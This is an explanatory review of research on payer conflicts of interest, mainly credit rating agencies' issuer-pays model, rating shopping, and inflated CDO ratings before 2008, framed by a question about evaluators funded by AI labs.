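# Do evaluators paid by AI labs publish less critical results? Evidence from credit ratings, auditing and other assessments paid for by the assessed party

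## What is a payer conflict, and how can its effect be measured?

A payer conflict is the conflict of interest an assessor has when its income depends on the party it assesses. Investors, regulators and the public rely on many assessments made under this conflict. A company that borrows by selling bonds pays a credit rating agency to grade its risk of default. Listed companies pay the accountants who audit their books, drug makers fund trials of their own drugs, and some of the outside organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities take money from the developers of those models.

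An assessor may lose a client by giving it a harsh verdict, so harsh verdicts may become rarer than they should be. Economists and medical researchers have worked for decades on measuring this effect, mostly in finance, auditing and medicine. Outside testing of AI models is only a few years old, so anyone studying how lab money affects it has to rely heavily on those older fields.

### Payment is one of four powers

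Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In such markets, they write, the auditor is "chosen by, paid by, and reports to the audited firm". These are separate powers, though one client usually holds them all. Choosing the assessor lets a client replace a strict one, and paying the assessor lets it reward a lenient one. A client may also set the scope of the work and the assessor's access (which questions, which documents, how many days on site), and may control whether anyone else reads the report.

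A reform can remove one of these powers and leave the rest in place. If a regulator picks the auditor but the client still pays, the client can no longer threaten to dismiss the auditor but keeps most of its other powers. An assessor that refuses all payment has no payer conflict in the strict sense, but it may still need the assessed party's permission to get access and to publish, and it can lose both if its report is harsh.

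*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes how agencies customarily sold credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The issuer (the borrower selling the debt) approached an agency, saw the proposed rating, and paid only if it wanted the rating made public. If it disliked the rating, it could go to another agency. Economists call funding by the issuer the issuer-pays model. In the investor-pays model, the people who buy the debt also buy the ratings.

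Having investors pay for ratings can also create a conflict of interest. Regulators restrict many banks, insurers and pension funds to highly rated debt, and some of them want to hold riskier debt that yields more. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) points out that these investors, like issuers, gain from inflated ratings, so an agency could have reason to inflate ratings whichever side pays.

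### How a verdict becomes too favourable

The most blatant way a payer conflict can affect results is catering, where the assessor shifts its verdict to win or keep the client. Assessors who mean to be honest may also favour the payer without noticing. A narrow scope can make a report flattering even when nobody's judgement is biased. For example, an inspector who may visit only two of a factory's five chimneys can write a favourable report in which every statement is true. A client can also suppress a report, or shop, which means seeking several opinions and using the most favourable.

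Shopping inflates results even when every assessor is honest and competent. Suppose a client asks two agencies about the same bond, and each opinion equals the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The higher opinion equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the inflation comes from the gap. The difference between the opinions has a standard deviation of √2 σ, which gives the gap a mean size of √2 σ × √(2/π), or 2σ/√π. A client that publishes only the higher opinion therefore gets a result that is, on average, half of that, σ/√π or about 0.56σ, above the truth. The best of three opinions is 0.85σ above the truth on average, and the best of five is 1.16σ above it. If σ is one notch on the rating scale, publishing the best of three inflates the rating by most of a notch on average.

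Real agencies read the same accounts and use similar methods, so their errors are correlated and issuers gain less from shopping. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure for two opinions falls from 0.56 to 0.40, and it would reach zero only if the agencies always agreed.

Suppression works in much the same way with a single assessor. Suppose a client commissions one honest report on each of many equally good products and withholds every report that comes out below average. The published half will be, on average, 0.80 standard deviations too high.

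In all these calculations the inflation grows in proportion to σ, so shopping among assessors inflates results most when the thing being assessed is hard to assess. Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model uses this point to explain why an upward bias in ratings would have appeared only in the years before the crisis, even though issuers had been paying since the 1970s. In the model, each agency's forecasts stay unbiased while the assets become more complex. Agencies tend to agree about simple bonds and disagree about complicated ones, so issuers of complicated bonds have more to gain from choosing the most favorable rating.

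A reader who knew that the client had consulted three agencies could correct the rating by subtracting 0.85σ, but readers usually see one rating and don't know how many agencies were consulted. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch, 2009), a law review article on the rating agencies, argues from research on investor behaviour that many users of ratings cannot make such corrections even when they know about the conflict. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017), a review of the academic evidence, found many anecdotes about shopping but weak statistical support, probably because outsiders, including researchers, cannot observe the ratings that issuers requested and then dropped.

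### Does reputation keep assessors honest?

Rating agencies make the serious counterargument that their business depends on their credibility, which they would soon lose if they sold favourable ratings. Cole and Cooley give the strongest version of this argument (Cooley, as their paper discloses, formerly sat on a Standard & Poor's board). Suppose an agency charges a price c for a rating that costs e to produce properly, and let β be the value today of a dollar of next year's income. An agency that does honest work every year earns c − e each time, which is worth (c − e)/(1 − β) in total today. An agency that issues random grades earns c, but only once, because the model assumes that everyone learns the truth at the end of the year and stops believing the agency. Honesty is therefore more profitable whenever (c − e)/(1 − β) exceeds c, which simplifies to βc > e. If β is 0.95 and an honest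 rating costs $95,000, any price above $100,000, or about 5% above cost, is enough. The condition is the same whether the issuer or the investor pays.

In ordinary corporate bonds, rating agencies' concern for their reputation seems to have outweighed the payer conflict between 1997 and 2002. Covitz and Harrison, in a 2003 study that Bae and colleagues review, examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and Standard & Poor's in those years. If the agencies had delayed bad news to please important clients, investors should have seen those clients' downgrades coming and marked their bonds down early. Instead, investors anticipated the downgrades of large issuers less than those of others.

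The risk to its reputation keeps an assessor honest only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose an assessor can keep a $1 million fee by inflating a verdict but would lose $20 million of future profit if anyone found out. Honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 5%. Bolton and colleagues derive the same rule in their model, where an agency inflates whenever its fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. In the model, an agency that privately judges an investment bad but calls it good is found out only if the investment defaults. If such private judgements are right 80% of the time and bad investments default 10% of the time, the chance of exposure is 8%, and an agency with $20 million at stake stays honest. If a boom then cuts the default rate to 5%, the chance of exposure falls to 4% and the same agency inflates.

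Even that overstates the strength of the reputation argument, because investors in the model can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default. Bolton and colleagues call this assumption somewhat extreme. In practice, a single default shows very little about whether the earlier rating was honest.

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) presents a model in which reputation restrains a rating agency only while a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When that share is too small, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. It may go through cycles of building trust and then exploiting it. In this model, a long clean record does not prove that an agency will stay honest.

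Cole and Cooley concede that the trade-off failed for mortgage securities. In their view, the agencies lost their reputation only for the products they had misrated, a distinct market that was large at first and then shrank rapidly anyway. If so, the outlook is worse than in the model of Mathis and colleagues, because an agency's other business can restrain it only when a scandal over one product also drives away customers for its other products.

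Competition might seem the natural cure, but Bolton and colleagues show how it can make things worse. Keep the honest agency that is right 80% of the time. A bad investment gets a good grade from it 20% of the time. With two such agencies, the chance that at least one of them errs in the issuer's favour is 36%, and the issuer publishes that one. Their model contains some investors who take ratings at face value, and under its assumptions a truthful monopoly serves the market better than two truthful competitors. (Two truthful competitors still beat a monopoly that inflates.)

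The same model shows why it helps to consider these powers separately. If the issuer must pay up front, whatever the grade, the agency no longer has a reason to cater to it. But the issuer can still hide a bad grade, so ratings shopping continues unless a rule requires every rating to be published. An agency that has already been paid also has less reason to do careful work.

### Four ways to measure the effect

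These arguments are theoretical, and we can't tell from them how large the effect is. Comparing the verdicts of paid and unpaid assessors can be badly misleading, because the two may assess different kinds of companies. Suppose that well-run companies are keener to commission an assessment, so that 80 in 100 paying clients are sound, while an unpaid watchdog picks companies of which only 50 in 100 are sound. Two assessors with identical standards would then report pass rates of 80% and 50%, and the whole gap would come from which companies they assessed.

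Access to information also complicates the comparison. A paid assessor often sees internal documents that an outsider does not, and may find faults or good reasons for reassurance in them. In October 2000 a US rule stopped companies from sharing private information with favoured investors but exempted the rating agencies. Bae and colleagues describe work by Jorion and co-authors which found that rating changes became more informative afterwards. Two assessors may therefore reach different verdicts because they had different information, even if the fee had no effect.

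A better design compares ratings of the same object under two payment models. Duflo and colleagues report that Strobl and Xia did this in 2011, using companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between clients can't explain a gap in their ratings. The agencies could still differ in access or in house style, since one may be more lenient in general. But the gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, and house style alone would not produce that pattern.

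Another design compares verdicts with evidence the assessor did not control, such as a bond's later default or downgrade, or a second, independent measurement, called a back-check. In Gujarat, a technical agency returned to the audited plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Back-checks show the error almost directly. Later outcomes are less direct evidence because a slump that nobody foresaw makes honest ratings look inflated, so the useful comparison is between assessors who faced the same slump.

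Random assignment is the strongest design, but also the rarest. Duflo and colleagues worked with the Gujarat regulator to randomly assign half of 473 industrial plants to new audit rules, so differences between plants, known or unknown, should not bias the comparison. Under the new rules, plants no longer chose their auditors, and auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, had their work back-checked and, in the second year, were paid partly for accuracy. Because these changes were introduced as a package, the experiment can show their combined effect but not whether payment alone matters.

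The remaining design compares one assessor's results before and after a change in who pays it. The natural case is the rating agencies' switch from charging investors to charging issuers in the 1970s. But an agency chooses when to switch, and the bond market changes over the same period, so the comparison needs a second agency that rated the same bonds throughout and did not change its payer at that time.

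## Did bond ratings rise when issuers began to pay for them?

In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Standard & Poor's (S&P), the other of the two largest rating agencies, did the same in July 1974. Until then, S&P still earned its money from readers. Both agencies rated many of the same bonds, so comparing their ratings from those years can help show whether ratings rose when issuers paid.

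### Why issuers began to pay

John Moody published his first manual of railroad ratings in 1909, and for about six decades the agencies earned their money by selling such manuals to investors. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, write that the agencies switched to charging issuers between 1968 and 1974, and suggest that photocopying may have caused the change. One subscriber could now copy a report for everyone who would otherwise have bought one. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why S&P switched four years later than Moody's.

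Issuers probably also became more willing to pay for ratings. The bankruptcy of the railroad company Penn Central in 1970 made investors more interested in credit quality, which gave sound borrowers a reason to buy a rating that would reassure them. Regulation gave issuers another reason. Since 1936, the US Treasury had barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals deemed speculative, so a good rating let an issuer sell to a large group of additional buyers, whether or not any investor paid to read the report.

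### What happened to S&P's ratings in 1974

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, using Moody's as the benchmark.

Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Its ratings then rose until the two agencies no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category while the others stayed put. They estimate that the higher ratings cut the yield issuers had to offer by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices, which implies a bond issue of about $51 million.

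Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected rating fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or with lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had simply adopted a more relaxed method in 1974, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

A change in regulation could also explain the rise in ratings. On June 26, 1975, less than a year after S&P's switch, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. It accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised, at first Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Behr and colleagues argue that this guaranteed the three agencies customers and gave them less reason to be careful. They found that bonds Moody's rated between July 1975 and December 1978 defaulted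 more often by the end of 1987 than bonds with the same Moody's rating from before the rule. When they limited the earlier group to ratings that Moody's had assigned or changed in the preceding 42 months, the later group's default rate was 2.83 percentage points higher. This is a large difference, since only about 2% of all the bonds rated before the rule in their full sample defaulted.

Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970, so a change of payer can't explain this decline. The decline doesn't refute Jiang and colleagues either. If the SEC's rule loosened both agencies' standards equally, it didn't change the gap between them, and S&P's total rise by 1978 was larger than the 20% they measured. If the rule loosened S&P's standards more than Moody's, it caused some of that 20%.

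Behr and colleagues also looked at the eleven months between S&P's switch and the new rule. Moody's ratings from those months performed no worse than its earlier ones, and they conclude that the regulation mattered more than the change in payment. But they tested only Moody's ratings, and S&P was the agency that had changed who paid it. Their test does suggest, although the number of defaults was small, that Moody's was still a steady benchmark during those months.

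### Inflated, or better informed?

A more basic limitation of the benchmark is that the gap between the two agencies' ratings doesn't by itself show which agency was right before 1974. S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, but S&P may have been too strict before then because it had too little information.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studies the same events and interprets the rise that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of more informative ratings. He argues that a contract between agency and issuer should encourage the issuer to share information that it keeps from the public. He found that where issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies later earned higher profits. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies.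 Differences between the two sets of ratings were associated with narrower bid-ask spreads (the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a bond), which tend to widen when dealers fear that the other side knows more than they do.

Only later defaults can show which of the two readings is right. Suppose the public accounts of 1,000 companies all look like BBB, the lowest investment grade, and 40 of the companies will default within ten years. Among companies that deserve an A, 1% default over the same period. Issuers then start to pay for their ratings, and the agency raises 200 of the 1,000 companies to A.

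- If private documents showed that those 200 really were A companies, about 2 of them will default. The other 38 defaults will fall among the 800 left at BBB, a rate of 4.75%.
- If the agency picked the 200 to please good clients, with no regard to risk, about 8 of them will default. That is 4%, the same rate as among the companies left behind.
- If 100 deserved the upgrade and the agency picked the other 100 as a favour, about 5 of the 200 will default, or 2.7%, against 4.3% of those left behind.

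The mixed case shows how Jiang and colleagues and Bonsall could both be right. The new ratings predict default better than the old ones because they separate safer companies from riskier ones better. They are also inflated, because the upgraded companies default at nearly three times the rate their grade implies. A test of whether ratings put companies in the right order would miss the inflation. Behr and colleagues found a similar pattern in Moody's ratings after 1975, when defaults rose within most grades but companies in each grade still defaulted more often than those in the grade above.

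Another problem with attributing the rise entirely to better information is that private information should include bad news as well as good. An agency whose ratings had been right on average would, on learning more, lower some and raise others, with little change in the average. Better information could have raised the average by a fifth of a category if S&P's old ratings had been too low overall, perhaps because its analysts rated cautiously when they knew little. Alternatively, issuers may have shared mainly good news and S&P may have failed to allow for that, which would itself be a form of inflation.

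Weaker companies are often harder to judge from outside, so a larger rise in their ratings could reflect either better information or catering to issuers. Better information less obviously explains why ratings would rise most for the bonds that bring in higher fees, although a company that pays more may also spend more time with the analysts. On balance, the fee result suggests a little catering alongside a real gain in information.

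Information from an issuer can mislead a rating agency that does not check it, even if the agency has no wish to flatter the issuer. An SEC staff report on New York City's debt (SEC, 1977) described how Moody's and S&P rated cities for a fee. Both agencies said that they relied on the city for the accuracy of its figures and did not try to verify them. In December 1972 Moody's raised the city's bonds to A. The staff noted that the city was then paying for day-to-day operations out of its capital budget, and concluded that the agencies had failed to adjust their ratings in time.

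The stakes in ordinary corporate bonds were fairly modest. According to a column on VoxEU, corporate bond ratings performed consistently well both when investors paid and when issuers did, and the ratings that failed were those of mortgage securities.

### Issuer-paid agencies against investor-paid ones

A few smaller agencies still sold their ratings to investors in the 1990s and 2000s, so researchers could compare those ratings with ones that issuers paid for. The best known of these agencies was Egan-Jones, which later took on issuer-paid work as well.

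Early studies focused mainly on how quickly agencies changed their ratings. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness...*, report earlier findings that Egan-Jones changed its ratings before Moody's and S&P did. A late downgrade is a kind of inflation because the rating stays too high in the meantime. Moody's, for example, cut Lehman Brothers by ten notches on the day the bank announced its bankruptcy filing in September 2008.

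An agency may also change its ratings slowly on purpose, because many users dislike frequent changes. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, adjusted for this when they compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, another agency funded by subscriptions. Moody's ratings were more stable, but they were slower to identify default risk even after this adjustment. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately. Because the comparison includes only one agency of each type, it can't separate the effect of who pays from the quality of the two agencies' methods.

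Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that the results depended on the agency. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither payment model produces stricter or more accurate ratings. Anyone who had compared Egan-Jones with only one of these agencies could easily have drawn a general conclusion about payment from a difference that was partly specific to the two firms.

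A comparison of averages may still hide inflation for particular clients. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019) looked for such inflation by examining what happened to companies that S&P and Egan-Jones rated differently. (James discloses that S&P had retained him as a paid expert in litigation over structured products, which is unlikely to have biased him towards the paper's findings.) If the disagreements reflected honest differences of judgement, then among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones rated lower should default more often than the rest, and those it rated higher should default less often.

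Only half of this was true. Companies that S&P rated above Egan-Jones defaulted more often than others in the same S&P category. When Egan-Jones gave the higher rating, default rates were no different from those of companies on which the agencies agreed. Egan-Jones's ratings therefore added information about default risk only when S&P's were higher, which is hard to explain unless S&P had some reason to rate generously. S&P's rating was also more often the higher of the two for issuers that brought it more revenue and for those near the border of investment grade.

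To get closer to identifying a cause, Badoer and colleagues used mergers and closures of brokerage firms. When a broker disappears, the companies it followed lose a stock analyst for reasons that have little to do with their own credit. With fewer outsiders publishing forecasts, an inflated rating is harder to spot. After such events, S&P became markedly more likely to rate the affected companies higher than Egan-Jones did, compared with other companies that had started with the same pair of ratings. This fits Bolton and colleagues' reputation argument that an agency inflates ratings more when it is less likely to be exposed.

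Investors seem to notice at least some of the inflation. Badoer and colleagues found that investors demanded higher yields where S&P was more favourable than Egan-Jones. Some of those companies then borrowed from banks and other well-informed lenders instead of selling bonds. Strobl and Xia, who compared the same two payment models, found no sign that bond yields reflected S&P's incentives to inflate, according to a passage reproduced on Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* page. The two results may be compatible, since an investor can see that two ratings disagree without knowing how much revenue an issuer brings to S&P. Even investors who know about inflation can't undo all the harm. If they know that two in ten A-rated companies don't deserve the grade, but not which two, they will also charge the eight deserving companies more to borrow.

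An investor-paid rival may also improve the quality of issuer-paid agencies' ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Competition among issuer-paid agencies seems to have the opposite effect. Badoer and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn in which ratings became more optimistic and less informative as Fitch gained market share. Fitch could take S&P's clients, but Egan-Jones sold to investors, so it was mainly a threat to S&P's reputation.

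Embarrassment may not fully explain what Xia found. Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, and it may have started covering them when investors and S&P were both becoming more interested in their credit. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, companies also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered them, particularly where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. This would have given S&P's analysts better information even if they felt no pressure from a rival.

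Issuer-paid agencies also became quicker to downgrade, though issuers still paid them. Berwart and colleagues found that Egan-Jones's lead on downgrades weakened after 2002, when Congress and the SEC were scrutinizing the large agencies. By then, a downgrade by Egan-Jones made one by an issuer-paid agency more likely for about six months, and the reverse was true for up to four months. Egan-Jones kept its lead on upgrades.

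### Investors can want inflated ratings too

Cole and Cooley point out that investors who must hold highly rated debt may also prefer generous ratings. American insurers, for example, hold more than 30% of US investment-grade corporate bonds, and their regulators require them to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) reports that an insurer with $100 million of bonds must hold $1.3 million of capital against them if they are rated BBB and $4.6 million if they are rated BB, the next letter grade down.

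An extra rating can reduce the capital an insurer must hold against a bond. Insurers' capital rules use the lower rating if a bond has two, and the second-lowest if it has three or more. Suppose Moody's rates a bond just below investment grade and S&P rates it just above. The insurer must then hold the capital required for a BB bond. If Egan-Jones also rates the bond, at BBB, S&P's rating becomes the second-lowest, and the capital requirement on $100 million of the bond falls by $3.3 million, while the insurer can keep collecting the yield of a riskier bond.

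Fazeli tested whether Egan-Jones catered to this demand, using ratings from 2013 to 2015. He sorted bonds within each regulatory category by yield and adjusted for the issuer's finances and the bond's terms. Egan-Jones gave higher-yield bonds better ratings, even though a higher yield normally signals higher risk and should, if anything, lead to a lower rating. For newly issued bonds in the three safest categories, the odds of a worse rating were about a third as high for the top quarter by yield as for the bottom quarter. At Moody's, Fazeli found no statistically clear link between yield and rating.

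If Egan-Jones was helping clients save capital, it should have been most generous to bonds just below a category with a lower capital charge, but the evidence for these bonds is weaker. Fazeli found a weak tendency towards generosity just below the safest category, where an upgrade cuts the charge from 1.3% to 0.4%. Just below investment grade, where an upgrade saves far more, Egan-Jones tended to be stricter. Fazeli's summary on the Oxford Law Blogs describes the results as stronger where a better rating would lower the capital charge, but the figures in the paper are more mixed.

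Investors who have sold a company's bonds or shares short would welcome a downgrade, because they profit if the price falls. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tang, Peytcheva and Li describe an experiment on how such interests affect ratings. They gave graduate business students the output of a credit model and told them whether an important client stood to gain from a rise or a fall in price. The students rated the same companies higher when the client would gain from a rise, and lower when it would gain from a fall. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated.

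The situation was realistic, though the participants were students rather than rating analysts. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned the rating agency Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. Sean Egan, its founder and main analyst, had received such information at least three times. The SEC's finding doesn't establish that this information changed any rating.

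Egan-Jones is therefore an imperfect benchmark for S&P. Comparing their ratings would understate the inflation in S&P's if Egan-Jones favoured high-yielding bonds, and overstate it if Egan-Jones marked companies down for short sellers. The default records that Badoer and colleagues collected are thus stronger evidence than the rating gaps.

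## How far did issuer payment inflate mortgage-related ratings before 2008?

Any inflation in corporate bond ratings was small compared with the failure of ratings on securities built from mortgages. In 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 pieces of structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans), nearly a third of which had carried the top rating, AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, consider two main explanations. The agencies may have rated too generously to win business, or their models may have been wrong. Both could be true, so it is hard to say how much damage issuer payment did.

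### From mortgages to AAA

A bank buys a few thousand mortgages, pools them, and sells investors claims on the pool's income. These claims are divided into tranches, which bear losses from defaults in a fixed order, starting with the lowest. Investors in the top tranche lose nothing until losses have wiped out every tranche below it, so their tranche can be much safer than the average mortgage in the pool.

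The lower-rated tranches were harder to sell, so banks bought them from many mortgage pools, combined them, and divided the new pool into tranches again. This new pool is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. Some CDOs hold corporate loans or bonds instead. In the mortgage-related CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, about 70% of the assets were mortgage and home equity securities. Another 19% were tranches of other CDOs, which mostly held housing debt too.

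*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how an agency decided how much of a CDO deserved AAA. The agency first set the highest chance of default it would accept, which at Fitch was 0.08% for a seven-year AAA tranche. A computer model then estimated how large the pool's losses could be at that probability. If there was only a 0.08% chance of losing more than 30% of the pool, the bottom 30% of the deal could absorb the losses up to that level, and the model supported an AAA rating for the other 70%. The bank also simulated the deal's cash flows to check that the tranche could still make its payments after losses of that size. A committee at the agency made the final decision and could depart from the model. Banks had free copies of the agencies' software, so they could design a deal around the likely result before they asked for a rating.

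A larger AAA tranche made the deal cheaper for the bank to fund. Griffin and Tang found that CDO tranches rated BBB paid investors 2.56 percentage points more a year than AAA ones. Every $1 million moved from BBB to AAA therefore saved $25,600 a year.

A small number of banks supplied most of this business, partly because a bank needs a sales force that can reach large investors and a lot of capital to hold loans until it can sell the securities. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) covers European and North American deals from 1999 to 2011. Its figures imply that the largest tenth of Moody's clients sold 58% of the deals Moody's rated, and about three-quarters by value. An agency that annoyed one of these banks risked losing years of fees.

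### One agency's ratings against its own model

Griffin and Tang obtained data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 from one of the big agencies, which their later work identifies as S&P. For each deal, they compared the AAA tranche that S&P's model supported with the one S&P approved. On average, the model supported AAA for 63.4% of the deal, and S&P gave it to 75.5%. Griffin and Tang call this difference of 12.1 percentage points the adjustment, and it was positive in 84% of deals. Their abstract describes the AAA tranches as 12.1% larger, but they were 19% larger relative to the model's figure.

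Suppose the agency's model supports an AAA rating for $630 million of a $1 billion CDO, but the agency rates $750 million AAA. The cushion that absorbs losses before the AAA investors do shrinks from $370 million to $250 million. If the pool later loses $300 million, the AAA investors lose $50 million, whereas the larger cushion would have protected them. The bank has also sold an extra $120 million at the AAA yield. If investors would otherwise have demanded the full BBB yield on that slice, the bank saves about $3 million a year, or about $20 million over the six or seven years that the assets in such deals typically lasted.

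Actual adjustments varied widely. In Independence III, a $300 million CDO that Bank of America arranged in 2002, S&P's model supported AAA for 78.9% of the deal, but the bank sold 82.7% as AAA, about $11 million more than the model supported. S&P added 26.8 percentage points in the fifth of deals where the model supported the least AAA (42.6% on average), and almost nothing in the fifth where it supported the most. As a result, CDOs with very different risks had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

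Griffin and Tang tested the reasons that agencies usually give for departing from the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the top tranche, and found that these explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. They could not rule out some other factor that their data missed. But deals with large adjustments did worse than the rest, when they should have held up at least as well if the adjustments reflected real strengths. The estimates imply that an extra 10 points of adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by roughly 20% to 40%, depending on the controls used.

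S&P also applied a looser default standard than the one it published. Before April 2007, only about 1% of the CDOs met its published standard for AAA, and more than 90% met only the standard for AA, two notches lower. Most new deals met the published standard from April 2007, but S&P kept judging older deals by the looser one. The looser standard increased the share of a deal rated AAA by about 2.7 percentage points.

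Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and worth 20.1% less, a difference of $86 billion across the sample. The banks gained much less than this. The estimate applies the BBB yield to the whole tranche, which in the example above would cost about $130 million, but a bank that couldn't get AAA for $750 million would have made the tranche smaller and given up $20 million at most.

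*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, by Griffin and Tang, provides a second comparison inside the agency. One department rated new deals and dealt with the banks, while another monitored the deals afterwards. Both used the same model, but with different assumptions. In 355 CDOs that both departments assessed within six months, the monitoring department's measure of how far the assets would default together was 14.9% higher. It judged the assets at least one notch worse in 37% of the deals and at least one notch better in 10%.

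The second assessment was harsher even for deals that already held nearly all their assets at the first rating, and the gap was generally larger before 2007. This suggests that later asset purchases and the worsening mortgage market in 2007 don't fully explain the gap. The monitoring department's assumptions also predicted later downgrades better than those of the department that rated new deals. On the monitoring department's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test, yet the agency left those ratings in place. The two departments may have differed in skill as well as incentives, although people in the industry generally thought that the department rating new deals had better pay and more staff.

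### Shopping or catering?

Banks could in principle have obtained inflated ratings from honest agencies by shopping. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested this explanation on 2,790 CDOs. A bank shops by dropping the stricter agency, but Moody's and S&P had both rated about 85% of the AAA debt in these deals. Of the tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value received AAA from both.

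If the agencies were honest, deals with only one AAA rating should have done worse, because they would include those that the other agency had turned down. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more yield on deals with one rating. A second rating therefore raised the price of a typical deal by around $1.5 million and cost about $500,000.

Deals that both agencies rated defaulted more often than deals that only one rated. The odds of a formal default notice for a deal with one rating were between about an eighth and a little over a third of the odds for a deal with two, depending on the statistical controls. Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite pattern in downgrades, which were about 6 percentage points more likely for securities with a single rating. But their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, and covered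 the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs' own tranches.

The default comparison is only moderate evidence for catering, because just 11% of the deals had a rating from only one of the two agencies, and those deals may have been unusual. Griffin and colleagues have stronger evidence from 716 CDOs for which they could reconstruct both agencies' calculations. Moody's and S&P's estimates of how likely the same assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together differed by 57%. When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions through one model, the AAA tranches differed in size by an average of 6% of the deal, yet the agencies' published ratings were nearly always identical.

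The agencies' adjustments help explain how this happened. When Moody's model supported 10 points more AAA than S&P's did, S&P raised its figure by about 7 points. When S&P's model supported 10 points more, Moody's raised its figure by about 3.5. The agencies didn't discuss ratings with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was likely to approve. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one especially doubtful deal. That deal's banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

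An agency might also move towards its rival because it thinks the rival has noticed something it missed. It should then respond about equally to a stricter rival and a more lenient one, whereas an agency that is catering should respond mainly to a more lenient one. The estimates lean towards catering, but with full controls the difference between the two responses was only weakly significant for S&P and not significant for Moody's.

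Later downgrades support catering more clearly. Deals with larger upward adjustments from either agency received more downgrades from that agency. Where S&P had originally judged a deal's assets riskier than Moody's did, it also tended to downgrade the deal further than Moody's did once the crisis came. The agencies had apparently still disagreed about the risk when they both rated the deals AAA. Yields at issue were unrelated to the adjustments, so investors had not been paid for the risk.

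### Favours to the largest clients

If agencies favored clients to keep their business, the clients that brought the most business should have received the best ratings. But large banks might also have deserved better ratings, for example because they were more skilled at putting deals together. Efing and Hau account for this by comparing how different agencies rated the same bank's deals. Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P 76% more structured business than it gave Fitch. If S&P rated the bank's deals more generously than Fitch did, the bank's skill couldn't explain the difference.

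Efing and Hau's main test covers 672 deals, 620 of them European. To compare whole deals, they converted each tranche's rating into the extra yield that investors usually demanded at that rating, then averaged across the deal. The average was 0.10 percentage points. After controlling for late payments on the underlying loans, insurance and other protections, they found that when a bank gave an agency roughly four times as much business (an increase of one standard deviation), the deal's rating improved enough to lower this figure by 41%, or 0.04 percentage points. (They treat a change in logarithms as a percentage; the exact conversion gives about 35%.) On the median deal of $1.18 billion, 0.04 points comes to about $470,000 a year.

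The favours were larger for deals with more tranches, which are harder for outsiders to check. They were also more than twice as large in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 as in the years outside the boom and the crisis. This fits Bolton and colleagues' model, in which agencies inflate ratings more during booms. The pattern appeared at all three big agencies, more strongly at S&P and Fitch than at Moody's.

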